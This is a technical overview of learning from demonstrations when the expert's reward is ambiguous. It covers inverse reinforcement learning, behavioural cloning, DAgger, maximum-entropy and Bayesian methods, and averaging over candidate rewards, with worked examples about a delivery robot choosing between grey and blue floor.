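# Learning from demonstrations when the reward is uncertain: averaging over rewards and caution outside the demonstrations

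## Why demonstrations do not settle what the expert wants

In learning from demonstrations, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns a task from a record of an expert performing it. Engineers use this approach when a task is easier to show than to specify, such as driving in traffic. The record contains the situations the expert met and what the expert did in each, but not the expert's objective. Researchers represent that objective as a reward function, which assigns each step a number for how good it is. Many reward functions fit the same record, and they can reward different behaviour in situations the expert never met.

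In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether an observer of optimal control could recover the cost function behind it, and economists took up similar problems in the 1970s (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*). Stuart Russell brought this question into machine learning in 1998. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) now means inferring a reward function from behaviour, usually to plan with it. The main alternative, behavioural cloning, learns to predict the expert's action from the state without using a reward.

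### States, rewards and returns

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. The next state s′ is random, with transition probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy π gives the probability π(s,a) of each action in each state, and a reward function r gives a number r(s,a) for each action in each state. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1, so later rewards count for less. The return of a policy is its expected discounted sum of rewards.

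A delivery robot at a junction can turn onto a grey or a blue strip of floor. Both strips lead to a charging dock, where the robot stays. The expert, a person with a remote control, always takes the grey strip. Suppose the reward is −1 for the turn, −1 for crossing a strip and +1 for every step at the dock, with discount factor γ = 0.9. The expert's return is then −1 − 0.9 + (0.81 + 0.729 + …) = −1.9 + 8.1 = 6.2.

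The same sum can run over states and actions instead of time steps. The occupancy d(s,a) of a policy says how often, with discounting, the policy visits state s and takes action a there:

d(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Probability(state s and action a at step t)

On the grey route the occupancy is 1 for the turn, 0.9 for the grey strip, 8.1 for waiting at the dock and 0 for everything blue. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding up gives 6.2 again. This works for any policy, because the expected reward at step t is itself a sum over states and actions, and one may add up over time first:

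return = Σ d(s,a) · r(s,a), over all states s and actions a

So the return is the dot product of the occupancy and the reward, each written as a list of numbers. The occupancy depends on the policy and the environment, and the reward contains everything about what the expert values. Some papers, including *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025), multiply the occupancy by 1 − γ so that its entries sum to one. The return is then the dot product divided by 1 − γ.

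In this form, planning is a linear problem. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) writes it as a search for the occupancy with the largest dot product with the reward, subject to the balance condition that each state's occupancy equals the discounted flow into it plus whatever starts there. This form also means that a state a policy never visits adds nothing to that policy's return, whatever the reward there.

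### Three models of the expert

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires a model of the expert, meaning an assumption about how the expert's behaviour depends on the reward. Three such models are common. To state them, let V(s) be the highest return obtainable from state s, and let Q(s,a) be the return from taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards.

An optimal expert follows a policy with the highest possible return. In every state the expert visits, the chosen action satisfies Q(s,a) = V(s).

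An expert with an entropy bonus also gains from acting unpredictably. This expert maximises the expected discounted sum of r(s,a) − λ log π(s,a), where λ > 0 sets the size of the bonus. The resulting policy is

π(s,a) = exp((Qλ(s,a) − Vλ(s)) / λ)

where Qλ and Vλ are the counterparts of Q and V with future bonuses included.

A Boltzmann expert chooses better actions exponentially more often, with π(s,a) proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/β). If one action is worth 1 more than another, the expert takes it about 2.7 times as often when β = 1 and about 22,000 times as often when β = 0.1. (Some papers, including Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, multiply by β where others divide, so a large β there means a careful expert.)

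The two noisy models differ in how the expert treats later choices. An expert with an entropy bonus takes their own future randomness into account, whereas a Boltzmann expert rates each action as if every later choice would be optimal. None of the three models describes people accurately. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, concede that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational, and their results, like most in this field, hold only if the assumed model is right.

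### The rewards that fit

The feasible set contains all reward functions consistent with the expert's behaviour under the chosen model. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised it implicitly for an optimal expert in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They called the problem of its size "degeneracy" and considered it a key issue for every method they proposed. Metelli and colleagues gave an explicit formula for the set in 2021, and *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extended it to tasks of fixed length.

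Suppose for now that the expert visits every state. A reward function then fits an optimal expert exactly when one can write it as

r(s,a) = V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)] + A(s,a)

Here V is any function of the state, E[V(s′)] is its expected value at the next state, and A(s,a) is zero for the expert's action and zero or negative for every other action.

One direction of the proof rearranges the definition of Q, which is Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[V(s′)]. The advantage A(s,a) is the difference Q(s,a) − V(s). It is never positive, since V(s) is the largest Q in the state, and it is zero for an optimal action. Substituting V(s) + A(s,a) for Q(s,a) and solving for r gives the formula.

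For the other direction, suppose we pick any V and any A that obeys the sign rule, and compute r from them. Then r(s,a) + γ · E[V(s′)] equals V(s) + A(s,a). The largest value of this sum over the actions is V(s), and the expert's action reaches it. V therefore satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, which defines optimal values. When γ is below 1, that equation has only one solution, so V is the true optimal value under r, and the expert's action is optimal.

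For the noisy experts the first two terms stay the same and the behaviour pins down the last one, as Lazzati and Metelli set out:

| Model of the expert | Last term of the reward |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 0 for the expert's action, any number ≤ 0 for the others |
| Entropy bonus | λ log π(s,a) |
| Boltzmann | β log(π(s,a) / largest π in state s) |

In the entropy-bonus row, V stands for Vλ. An observer can learn more from a noisy expert than from an optimal one, because an optimal expert's choices show only which action is best, while the frequencies of a noisy expert's choices also show how much better it is. V is still undetermined in all three rows. Cao and colleagues calculate that with n states and k actions, a reward function has n × k entries and a policy supplies n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n free, one value of V for each state. On a ten-by-ten grid with five actions,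 perfect knowledge of a noisy expert's policy fixes 400 of the reward function's 500 dimensions, while perfect knowledge of an optimal expert's policy fixes none and only constrains the reward function with inequalities.

### What the formula leaves free

Changing V while keeping A the same is called potential shaping. It adds Φ(s) − γ · E[Φ(s′)] to the reward, for some function Φ of the state. Along any path, the −γΦ(s′) from one step cancels the +γΦ(s′) from the next, leaving only Φ of the starting state. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies is unchanged. For noisy experts, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives a second explanation. The policy depends only on differences in value between actions in the same state, so raising all of those values equally does not change the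 behaviour.

Adding a constant c to every reward is the special case in which Φ equals c/(1 − γ) everywhere. This is harmless only if behaviour cannot change how long the task lasts, as *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) explains. If the robot could end its run at will, a constant of −1 per step would favour stopping early and +1 would favour continuing.

Multiplying the reward by a positive number also leaves an optimal expert's behaviour unchanged, since V and A scale by the same factor. A noisy expert's rate of mistakes depends on the reward's scale, so rescaling leaves its behaviour unchanged only if λ or β changes to compensate. The unknown scale matters little when planning with a single reward, but it affects what an average over several rewards means.

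If the expert is optimal, the sizes of the penalties in A are also free, and they may all be zero. A constant reward, which makes every action equally good, therefore fits any behaviour. Skalse and colleagues exclude most such cases by assuming that the expert takes every optimal action some of the time, so any action the expert never takes must be strictly worse. This is a strong assumption, because an expert may always take the same one of two equally good routes.

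These freedoms allow rewards that have nothing in common to fit the same demonstrations. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, mention the simplest reward that always fits, which gives 0 for the expert's action and −1 for any other. This is the formula with V set to zero. In the robot example, the original reward is about reaching the dock, while this one depends only on agreement with the person holding the remote control. Both make the grey route optimal in the expert's building, and no number of recordings from that building could distinguish them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) makes the general statistical point that when two rewards produce the same distribution of behaviour, the data have the same distribution under both, so no estimator can separate them.

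The ambiguity does no harm if the learner needs only an optimal policy for the same environment and picks a reward with the same optimal actions as the true one. Skalse and colleagues prove that it can do harm when the environment changes. If rewards may depend on the next state as well as on s and a, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can have any expected value under the new transition probabilities wherever they differ from the old ones.

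### States the expert never visits

Most experts visit only part of the environment. The states that appear in the demonstrations form the covered region, and all others are uncovered. Early definitions of the feasible set required the expert's policy to be optimal in every state. Demonstrations don't show what the expert would do in uncovered states, so Lazzati and colleagues required only that the expert earn the highest possible return from the starting state. This weaker requirement admits more rewards, but the two definitions coincide when the expert reaches every state.

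In an uncovered state, the formula for r no longer constrains the reward. Any reward there still splits into a V part and an A part, but the learner has observed no action for which A must be zero. One condition remains at the border of the covered region, where an action that leads out must not become better than the expert's own. In symbols, r(s,a) + γ · E[V(s′)] may not exceed V(s) for any action a in a covered state s.

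For the robot, the border is the junction, where the expert's route is worth 6.2. If turning towards blue earns −1, the same as turning towards grey, then crossing the blue strip can earn at most −1, the same as crossing grey. There is no lower limit, so −1 and −1,000 fit the demonstrations equally well. If the reward for the turn can also vary, crossing blue floor may earn +100, provided the turn towards it earns −91.9 or less, which offsets the gain from crossing. If the expert's building had no blue floor, even this constraint disappears, and the reward for blue can be any number.

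In theory, noisy experts leave fewer states uncovered. They give every action some probability, so unlimited demonstrations would cover every state except those that can't be reached from the start. In practice, covering some of the reachable states may take a very large number of demonstrations.

### Too few demonstrations, and ambiguity that more cannot remove

Bajgar and colleagues distinguish two reasons for uncertainty about the reward. The number of demonstrations is limited, and even with unlimited demonstrations, several rewards would explain the behaviour equally well.

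More demonstrations can fix the shortage of data. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, one visit to that state shows the action, so the demonstrations only need to cover every state the expert ever visits. A bound by Lazzati and Metelli puts the number of demonstrations needed at log(m/δ)/q, where m is the number of such states, q is the chance that a single demonstration passes through the rarest of them, and δ is the accepted risk of missing one. With 50 states, a rarest state that appears in 5% of demonstrations and a 5% risk, 139 demonstrations are enough. This number is modest, but it doubles if the rarest state appears half as often.

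The blue strip shows how the two kinds of uncertainty combine. Suppose a Boltzmann expert turns towards blue on 1% of trips. The chance that 50 recorded trips contain no blue turn is about 61%. With 500 trips it falls to 0.7%, and with many more the learner can measure the 1% itself. From that frequency it can compute that the blue route is worth β ln 99, or about 4.6β, less than the grey one. This difference is for the whole route, so even a million more trips through the same junction would only make the estimate more precise, without revealing whether the expert dislikes blue floor or the turn that leads to it.

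Demonstrations under varied conditions can separate the two. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can determine the reward up to a constant by seeing experts maximize the same reward plus an entropy bonus under two discount factors, or in two environments whose transitions differ enough. They credit Amin and coauthors with a similar result for optimal experts and rewards that depend only on the state, in which observing the expert in several suitably chosen environments determines the reward up to a constant and a scale. Both results require observing the expert under new conditions, which a learner with a fixed set of recordings cannot do.

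Such a learner may still encounter the new surroundings. Suppose the robot is moved to a second building, where the short route to the dock crosses blue floor and the long route is grey. If the first building had no blue floor, the recordings made there are equally consistent with a reward that favours the short route and one that favours the detour. The designers have to supply a rule for choosing between the two rewards.

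## Copying the expert, or inferring one reward

Behavioural cloning avoids the choice between rewards altogether. The learner searches for the policy with the largest value of

Σ log π(s,a), over all recorded pairs of state s and action a

This sum is the log-likelihood of the expert's actions. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (Pfeifer, Pronovost et al., 2026) gives it as the usual objective for cloning. The approach goes back to 1989, when Dean Pomerleau recorded camera images and steering angles while driving and trained a small neural network to predict the angle from the image. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) calls this the seminal work in the field.

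### The case for copying

A good enough copy makes the reward irrelevant. The return is the dot product of occupancy and reward, so if no reward is larger than R in size, the returns of the copy and the expert differ by at most

R · Σ |d(s,a) − d_E(s,a)|, over all states s and actions a

where d_E is the expert's occupancy. This holds for every such reward at once, including the expert's own, so the learner never has to find out which one that is.

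Suppose a copy of the robot's expert turns towards blue on 1% of trips. The occupancies of the two turns change by 0.01 each and those of the two strips by 0.009 each, so with rewards of size at most R, the return changes by at most 0.038R. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, that is at most 0.038, which is tiny next to the expert's return of 6.2. But if the reward for crossing blue floor were −1,000, the same slip would lower the expected return by about 9, more than the expert's whole return. We can use this argument without knowing which reward is right, but only if we know a limit on the size of the rewards.

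In *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, Syed and Schapire add a practical argument for cloning. Methods that infer a reward typically assume that it is a weighted sum of known features, and they run a reinforcement learning algorithm as a subroutine, so they have all of its difficulties. Syed and Schapire find this odd, since demonstrations from a good expert should make a problem easier. Cloning needs only a classifier, and classification is the best-understood problem in machine learning.

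### How small errors add up

The log-likelihood measures the copy's actions in states the expert visited, but once the copy is in control, its own actions determine which states come next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much worse the copy can perform as a result.

Take a task of T steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Suppose that at every step, in the states the expert meets, the copy picks a different action with probability at most ε. Over a whole run by the expert, the chance of at least one disagreement is then at most Tε. Runs without a disagreement are equally likely under both policies. A run with one may lose everything the task had to offer, which is at most T. The expected loss is therefore at most

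Tε × T = T²ε

If errors didn't affect later inputs, the copy would make only Tε mistakes. In discounted tasks, 1/(1 − γ) roughly replaces T.

Mistakes can actually grow with the square of the sequence length, as the bound allows. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. During training, the learner uses the correct previous item and errs with probability ε. When it runs on its own, it uses its previous output, so one error makes the following outputs wrong until a second error happens to undo the first. With ε = 0.1%, the formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 steps, compared with 0.1 if errors were independent. In 200 steps it gives 17.7, nearly four times as many. This is still a worst case, and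 newer bounds for cloning are smaller under some conditions.

This also happens in practice. Bagnell describes a linear predictor that learned from a person's driving to steer a car in a racing game. It failed three or four times per lap. Bagnell rules out the usual explanations, because a linear predictor was adequate for the task, errors on held-out images were close to the training errors, and no amount of extra data fixed the problem. A small steering error took the car towards the edge of the road, where the person had rarely driven, so the next prediction was worse.

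The bound assumes a copy that can agree with the expert nearly all the time, which is impossible when the expert acts randomly. If an expert tosses a coin to choose between two equally good actions, any deterministic copy disagrees with the expert half the time but loses nothing. Syed and Schapire prove that, with rewards between 0 and R, a deterministic copy of any expert loses at most 2√ε · T²R. If the expert falls short of the best possible return by Δ, the copy loses at most 4εT³R + Δ. The error rate must fall to a quarter to halve the first bound, but halving the error rate is enough to halve everything in the second except Δ, so copying a good expert takes fewer demonstrations.

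The copy does badly after a mistake because the loss function has a term for each recorded pair and none for any other state. Two policies that agree in the covered region and differ everywhere else therefore have the same loss. Which of them training produces depends on the network's architecture, its initial weights and the optimiser, none of which has anything to do with the task.

One remedy is to assume that similar states require similar actions. Pfeifer and colleagues' policy finds the recorded states nearest to the current one, predicts an action from each and combines the predictions. With the same demonstrations, it improved on standard cloning by 15–46% on simulated control and manipulation tasks. The assumption helps a car that has drifted slightly off centre, but not the robot in the second building, which has to decide whether a detour is worth the extra distance.

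### Letting the expert correct the copy

Another remedy is to collect the missing data. In Ross and colleagues' DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), the learner first clones the demonstrations and then runs the resulting policy. The expert labels every state the policy reaches with the action they would have taken there. The learner adds these labels to the data, trains a new policy on all of it and repeats the process. If the car drifts to the edge of the road, the next dataset includes how the expert would have steered from there.

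The guarantee depends on u, the most that one wrong action can reduce the total reward if the expert controls every later step. Let ε now be the copy's error rate in the states it reaches itself. Suppose the expert controls all T steps, and we hand them to the copy one at a time, beginning with the first. Each handover loses reward only if the copy disagrees with the expert in the state it has reached, and then at most u. So the total loss is at most uTε. Ross and colleagues show that after roughly uT rounds of DAgger, the loss of at least one of the policies exceeds this bound by at most a constant, where ε is the lowest error rate that any single policy could achieve on all the states collected.

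If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows with T instead of T², but if one mistake ruins the task, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. Bagnell reports that in the racing game, DAgger soon brought failures down to nearly zero per lap with the same number of labelled examples as plain cloning. DAgger needs an expert who stays available to label states, and the agent sometimes has to enter bad states to learn about them. The labels cover only places the agent has been, so the robot would have to drive in the second building before anyone could correct it there.

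Sometimes the learner cannot copy the expert everywhere, for instance because a robot's sensors pick up less than a person's eyes do. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, argue that such a learner must interact with the environment to find out which of its unavoidable mistakes have especially bad consequences. A reward function captures those consequences, whereas the log-likelihood only measures how often the copy errs.

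### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features of the state, r(s) = w · φ(s). In driving, a feature might record whether the car is in the right lane or has just hit something. The learner knows the features φ but not the weights w. The return is then

return = w · μ, where μ = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)]

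The vector μ holds the policy's feature expectations, the discounted amount of each feature it collects. It summarizes the occupancy in k numbers instead of one for each state and action. If a policy's μ is within ε of the expert's, its return is within ε of the expert's for every w of length at most 1. The reasoning is the same as for copying, but it covers a smaller class of rewards, so the policy only has to match the expert's μ and not the whole occupancy. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee requires a number of demonstrations that grows slightly faster than k and doesn't depend on the number of states.

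Their algorithm looks for such a policy in four steps:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for these weights, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, some mixture of the policies on the list matches the expert to within ε. The agent follows the mixture by drawing one policy at random at the start of each run.

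The robot's three features are being on grey floor, being on blue floor and being at the dock. The expert's feature expectations are (0.9, 0, 8.1). Suppose the robot can also wait at the junction but cannot stop on a strip. If the algorithm starts from a policy that waits forever, with expectations (0, 0, 0), step 2 gives weights of about (0.11, 0, 0.99), almost entirely on the dock. If it starts from the blue route, with expectations (0, 0.9, 8.1), the weights are about (0.71, −0.71, 0), with none on the dock. In both cases the best policy is the grey route, which matches the expert's expectations exactly, so the algorithm stops. Abbeel and Ng say that their method may never recover the expert's reward. Their guarantee doesn't require recovering it, because the guarantee only covers the environment of the demonstrations.

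The method was tested on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into blocks of 16 by 16, where a few blocks carried a reward. It came close to the expert's return with far fewer recorded runs than three simple ways of copying the expert. The comparison favoured the inferred reward, since the features matched the true reward exactly and the planner was given the transition probabilities, while one of the copying methods acted at random in every unrecorded state. But the result shows how much features can reduce the number of recorded runs needed, because the learner can apply what it learns from one cell to all 256 cells in its block.

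Abbeel and Ng demonstrated five driving styles in a simulator for two minutes each, including one where the driver hits as many cars as possible. The learned policies reproduced all five. There was no true reward to score them against, and a person chose the final policy for each style by inspection.

### Rules for picking one reward

Many policies can have the same feature expectations, and many reward weights can produce the same policy, so matching the expert's features does not determine a unique policy or a unique reward. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) resolve the ambiguity about policies by choosing the probability distribution over whole paths that has the highest entropy, meaning the most even one, among those whose average feature counts match the expert's.

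To find it, attach a multiplier θ to the matching condition and set the derivative of the entropy to zero. This gives log P(path) = θ · f(path) + constant, where f(path) counts the features along the path. So

P(path) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The multipliers θ turn out to be reward weights, and equally rewarding paths are equally likely. If actions have certain outcomes, this describes an expert with an entropy bonus of λ = 1. For uncertain outcomes, the 2008 paper uses an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour.

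The learner then finds the θ that makes the recorded paths most probable. The gradient of the log-likelihood is the expert's average feature count minus the model's, so each update raises the weights of features that the expert collects more often than the model predicts. To compute the model's count without listing every path, the algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to get the probability of each action, then forwards from the start to get the expected visits to each state.

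Suppose the robot's expert takes the grey route on 99% of trips and the only possible paths are the two routes. If the weights start at zero, they settle at about +2.3 for grey floor and −2.3 for blue, since their difference must equal ln 99. The weight for the dock stays at zero because both routes reach it, so its gradient is always zero. The entropy principle determines a single distribution over paths, but many rewards produce that distribution, and the one learned depends on the starting weights.

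The maximum entropy model differs from the Boltzmann expert when routes branch. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third. A Boltzmann expert splits the probability equally between the two first roads, so the separate route gets a half and the other two get a quarter each.

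Maximum margin planning chooses differently, by looking for the reward that sets the expert furthest apart from the alternatives. In the version that Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, present, the learner minimises ‖w‖² + Cξ subject to

w · μ_E ≥ w · μ_j + m(π_E, π_j) − ξ, for every alternative policy π_j

Here m is larger for policies that differ more from the expert's, so these must score lower by a wider margin. The slack ξ allows violations, with a penalty weighted by C. Without slack, there may be no weights that meet every condition when the expert is imperfect. Ziebart and colleagues object that the method still does badly when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative, which they say happens often with real data.

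A third rule takes the most probable reward, the one that maximises the prior probability times the likelihood of the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues point out that allowing for sampling error in the feature counts turns their own method into this rule, with a prior that favours weights of zero. If the expert never takes the blue route, maximising the likelihood alone would push the two floor weights apart without limit, and such a prior prevents this. If the demonstrations contain no blue floor and no way to reach it, the likelihood is the same for every blue weight, so the most probable value is at the prior's peak.

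### When the surroundings change

The strongest reason to infer a reward is that the agent can use it to plan in new surroundings. Abbeel and Ng call the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". It still ranks the options when the start state, the transition probabilities or the constraints change, whereas a policy only specifies what to do in the original surroundings. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a city quickly. A robot that clones the expert learns to turn right at a particular junction, but this doesn't tell it what to do at a junction the expert never reached. If it has instead inferred a preference for fast roads with few stop signs, it can plan a route through streets it has never seen.

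Taxi data from Ziebart and colleagues test part of this claim. They recorded 25 drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks and fitted 22 weights, for features such as road type and turns, to a fifth of the usable trips. They used these weights to predict 7,403 other trips from only the start and destination. The predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the real ones, against 77.3% for a Boltzmann model, 75.3% for maximum margin and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. One set of weights therefore worked for many destinations, but it beat the fastest-route prediction by only about six points, and the city, drivers and kinds of road were the same as in training.

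Lazzati and Metelli object that picking any one reward from the feasible set assumes the best case. The resulting policy is right if that reward happens to be the expert's, but nothing in the method makes this likely. They call such methods overly optimistic and cite earlier experiments in which these failed to generalise.

The robot example shows how this can happen. Suppose the blue route in the second building has one strip and the grey route has three. The weights (0.11, 0, 0.99), which favour the dock, send the robot along the blue route. The weights (0.71, −0.71, 0) and the maximum-entropy weights send it on the grey detour. Under the expert's true reward, which treats both colours alike, the blue route earns 6.2 and the detour 3.1, so half the return depends on which policy the algorithm started from. If the expert had been avoiding blue floor because it is dangerous, the detour would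 be right and the weights that favour the dock would cause an accident.

Defenders of inference reply that we can shrink the feasible set. The most direct way is to record the expert in several environments. For example, one demonstration in a building where blue is the shorter route would show whether the expert accepts a detour to avoid blue.

Several experts can also help, provided they differ in a known way. We can use Cao and colleagues' result about two discount factors to answer the earlier question of whether the expert dislikes blue floor or the turn that leads to it. Suppose two experts have the same reward and an entropy bonus of λ = 1, but the patient one has γ = 0.9 and the impatient one has γ = 0.5. Both count the penalty for the turn in full, but a penalty for the floor comes a step later, so the impatient expert gives it less weight. If the patient expert crosses the blue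 floor on 1% of trips, the impatient one will also cross it on 1% if they dislike the turn, but on about 7% if they dislike the floor.

The remaining reply is to assume more structure. If the designers leave floor colour out of the features, no inferred reward can favour the detour. Abbeel and Ng show that such simplification does little harm in the original environment, where the loss is at most proportional to the largest error in describing the true reward with the features. Features also allow what is learned from the demonstrations to apply to states they don't cover. If no taxi took a particular street, but it is a two-lane local road like many others, its features are familiar and the weights apply to it. This works only for features that vary in the recordings, so it doesn't help with blue floor if the first building had none.

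## Averaging over the rewards that fit the demonstrations

An agent does not have to commit to one of the rewards that fit the demonstrations. It can keep them all, give each a probability and choose the policy with the highest return on average. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), start from a prior P(r), the probability of each reward function before any demonstrations, and update it with Bayes' rule:

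P(r | demonstrations) ∝ P(r) · Π [ exp(Q_r(s,a)/β) / Σ_b exp(Q_r(s,b)/β) ]

The product runs over all recorded pairs of state s and action a, and the sum runs over all actions b available in s. Q_r is the optimal action value under reward r, so each factor is the probability that a Boltzmann expert with reward r would take the recorded action. The result is the posterior. Known transition probabilities drop out of it because they multiply the likelihood of every reward by the same number.

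Suppose the robot considers two rewards, equally probable at first. One gives −1 for crossing blue floor, the same as for grey. The other gives −11, which makes the blue route worth 9 less. A Boltzmann expert with β = 1 takes the grey route half the time under the first reward and 99.99% of the time under the second. Five recorded trips that all take the grey route therefore have a probability of 1/32 under the first reward and nearly 1 under the second, so the first reward's probability falls from 50% to 3%. Recordings from a building without blue floor would leave it at 50%.

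The expert may make mistakes and the recordings may be incomplete. Evidence from several experts who share a reward can be combined by multiplying the likelihoods. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that the maximum margin and maximum entropy rules may discard the true reward if it lacks the property they select for, whereas a posterior keeps every reward the prior allows.

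One can also put the prior on the expert's policy. *Imitation Learning with a Value-Based Prior* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) gives each policy π a prior probability proportional to exp(αV(π)), where V(π) is the policy's return under a rough reward that the designers write down. This reduces the number of demonstrations the learner needs, but it still learns a policy for only one environment.

### One average reward is enough

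Averaging over infinitely many rewards sounds as if it required infinitely many planning problems, but Ramachandran and Amir showed that one will do. Write E for the average over the posterior and d for the occupancy of a policy π. Then

average return of π = E[Σ d(s,a) · r(s,a)]
= Σ d(s,a) · E[r(s,a)]
= return of π under the mean reward

The second line holds because the occupancy depends on the policy and the environment but not on the reward. So the policy with the highest average return is optimal for the mean reward.

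The same policy minimises expected regret. The regret of a policy π under a reward r is the best possible return under r minus the return of π under r. The best possible return doesn't depend on π, so minimising expected regret means maximising expected return.

Take the second building, where the short route crosses one blue strip and the detour crosses three grey ones. The robot gives a 90% probability to −1 for blue floor and 10% to −20:

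| | Blue earns −1 (90%) | Blue earns −20 (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return of the blue route | 6.2 | −10.9 | 4.5 |
| Return of the detour | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Regret of the blue route | 0 | 14.0 | 1.4 |
| Regret of the detour | 3.1 | 0 | 2.8 |

The blue route is better by 1.4 on both measures. The mean reward for blue floor is −2.9, and planning with that mean alone gives the blue route the same return of 4.5. The robot takes the detour only if the mean falls below about −4.4.

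If the prior and the model of the expert are right, no other way of turning the recordings into a policy has lower expected regret than averaging, and planning takes no more computation than it would for a single reward. The same holds in any environment with known transition probabilities, so the robot can learn the posterior over rewards in one building and plan with the mean reward in another.

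Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random tasks with 10 to 1,000 states. One of their experts had stopped learning shortly before reaching the optimal policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Averaging lost less return than Ng and Russell's algorithm, even though the true rewards came from a Gaussian distribution and the learner assumed a uniform prior.

Their theorem is slightly more general than the proof supports. They measure the loss from each starting state separately, combine the losses with a norm, and state that the mean reward is best for any norm. The proof works for the sum of the losses but not for the largest loss, because a mistake in one state does not increase the largest loss if another state already has a bigger loss.

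The average also depends on the scale of the rewards. If one candidate reward's values are ten times as large as another's, it counts ten times as much when the two are equally probable. Adding potential shaping to the candidates still doesn't change which policy is optimal under the average.

### Where the argument breaks down

The proof takes the occupancy out of the average over rewards, which is only possible if the agent's behaviour does not depend on which reward is true. This condition fails when the agent can still learn about the reward while acting, because its observations, and therefore its later actions, vary with the reward.

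*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) separates a learning phase, in which a person and a robot both act, from a deployment phase, in which the robot acts alone and gets no more evidence. The mean reward is the right objective in the deployment phase. In the paper's example, a robot makes office supplies for a person who values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. It can make 50 of each or 90 of one kind. If every θ between 0 and 1 is equally probable, the mean is ½, so 50 of each is worth 50 and 90 of one kind is worth 45. If the robot first watches the person make two paperclips, it can infer that θ is above ½, which raises the mean to ¾ and makes 90 paperclips worth 67.5. If the person makes two staples instead, 90 staples are worth the same. Watching therefore raises the expected reward from 50 to 67.5, but a planner that uses only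 the mean reward gives watching no value.

While the agent is still learning, it has to solve a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the true reward is a hidden part of the state and the agent plans over its beliefs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the cooperative problem reduces to a POMDP in which the number of actions grows exponentially with the number of possible rewards. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which let them solve larger problems.

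The argument can also fail when the transition probabilities are uncertain. The occupancy is then uncertain too, and the average of occupancy times reward equals the product of their averages only if the two are uncorrelated. Demonstrations tend to correlate them. If an expert never uses a passage, the floor behind its door may be bad, or the floor may be good and the door locked. Suppose the robot assigns 50% probability to an open door with a reward of −10 behind it and 50% to a locked door with +10 behind it. Trying the door loses 5 on average, because the robot gets through only in the bad case. Planning with the mean reward behind the door, which is 0, would miss this loss. An agent in this position needs the joint posterior over rewards and transitions.

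A designer who wants to give bad outcomes more weight than their probability cannot use the theorem either, because the measures that do this are not linear in the reward. One such measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over a chosen worst fraction of cases.

### When the mean contradicts the expert

Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), object that the posterior includes rewards under which the expert behaved badly, and that these can shift the mean reward so far that its optimal policy disagrees with the demonstrations. They construct a chain of five states. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with 0.4, and the other always returns to the left end. The true reward is 1 at the right end, 0.1 at the left end and 0 in between, so the expert always tries to move right. The learner knows the three middle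 rewards and sees the optimal action in every state. Even with a prior centred on the true rewards, the optimal policy for the mean reward takes the returning action in the leftmost state, while the optimal policy for the most probable reward matches the expert's in every state.

This cannot happen if the expert is exactly optimal. Every reward in the posterior then satisfies d_E · r ≥ d · r, where d_E is the expert's occupancy and d is any other policy's. Averaging over the posterior gives the same inequality for the mean reward, so the expert's policy is also optimal for the mean reward. The contradiction comes from the Boltzmann model, which leaves some probability that the expert's actions were mistakes. If the expert does make mistakes at that rate, departing from the demonstrations is right on average.

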